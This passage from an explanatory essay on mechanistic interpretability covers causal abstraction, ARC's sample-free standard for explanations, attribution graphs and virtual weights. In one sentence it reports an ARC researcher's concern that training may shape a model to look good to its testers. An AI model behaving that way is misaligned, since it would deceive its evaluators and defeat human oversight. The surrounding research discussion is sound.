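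Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result. If the correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched an algorithm perfectly to a language model that had random weights and could not do the task. Most researchers allow only linear correspondences, which rules out the trick with squares. But this restriction assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, which researchers still dispute.

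Even a linear correspondence can mislead if researchers train it to produce the largest effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares such learned swaps with swaps of a component's whole state. When the researchers froze the attention weights, the whole-state swaps kept 90% of their effect. The additional effect of the learned swaps came largely through changes in those weights. An attention weight of 0.01 becomes large only if its score rises by about log(100), or 4.6. A learned swap can produce such a rise when a whole-state swap does not, so it may change the output through a route the network was not using.

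### Accounts that do not rely on samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has a stricter view of what counts as mechanistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher speaking only for himself says one should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. He applies this to components as well as whole models, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, one may not assume that they are correlated in general.

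ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how demanding this is. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a function's average output is 0, and someone then tries 100 of its 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC would estimate the average as 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, rather than the 1 that ordinary sampling would give, because nothing in the function's known structure connects the 100 inputs to the rest.

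The purpose is to estimate the probability of rare disasters. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and no realistic number of samples would include one. Someone who knows how the conditions combine can still calculate the probability. The ARC researcher also worries that training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers. He allows sampling to find out which inputs people will give a model, since nobody has optimised those inputs to deceive.

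A tree of gates can meet this standard. Someone who knows the wiring and checks every row of each gate's truth table can deduce the output for every input. Each check changes one gate's inputs and records the result, so local tests can support a fully general account if they cover everything each part can do.

Attribution graphs do not work this way. A feature in the replacement model has an exact formula, but people give it a label such as "Texas" by looking at some of the texts that activate it and assuming that the others are similar. Even in arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature was for any sum ending in 5. When they looked at its activity on every two-digit sum, they found that it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

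ARC's standard is too strict as a test of intelligibility, because people can have good reasons to expect a pattern to continue without being able to deduce that it will. It also doesn't require that anyone understand the explanation, which may be as long and unreadable as the network. ARC wants an algorithm that can use it. ARC's older post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that finding an explanation humans can understand is significantly harder than finding any explanation at all.

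ARC has algorithms that estimate the average output of some randomly weighted networks more efficiently than sampling. But it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and one of its researchers says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it in an estimate.

### From many graphs to one account

A general account needs parts that recur across prompts, and attribution graphs already have trouble providing them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand gets around this for one prompt, but a different subset of the group may be active on the next.

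The account also needs connections that do not depend on the prompt. The replacement model provides some, because each feature writes a fixed pattern that later features read in a fixed way. The strength of the connection from a feature s to a later feature t is its *virtual weight*, V. With millions of features, many virtual weights are large even though the two features are never active together, so those connections have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply V by E[aₛaₜ]/E[aₜ], the average activation of s weighted by the activation of t. The highest-ranked connections are then much easier to interpret.

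This remedy relies on how features behave in a sample of texts, which would violate ARC's standard. It also misses a feature that consistently prevents another from activating, because the two are never active together. Virtual weights also leave out effects that pass through attention, which vary from prompt to prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues came closest to a general account when they studied addition. They used all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked only at features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both lead to features for saying a number ending in 5. This account covers much more than the graph for 36 + 59. They could produce it because they could list every problem and knew what addition is. Nobody can list every question about geography, let alone every request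 people make of a language model.

For such behaviour, researchers have to state when a mechanism applies and then look for exceptions. They could use a few dozen graphs to write a rule for when Claude works out the state before naming its capital and when it uses a shortcut. They would then use the rule to predict the effect of replacing the state in new prompts, before computing any more graphs. These prompts should include unfamiliar cities, other languages and three-step questions, because a rule that has worked only on prompts like the original ones may not hold for others. They would also have to count the prompts where the graphs reveal nothing, currently about three-quarters of those Lindsey and colleagues tried.
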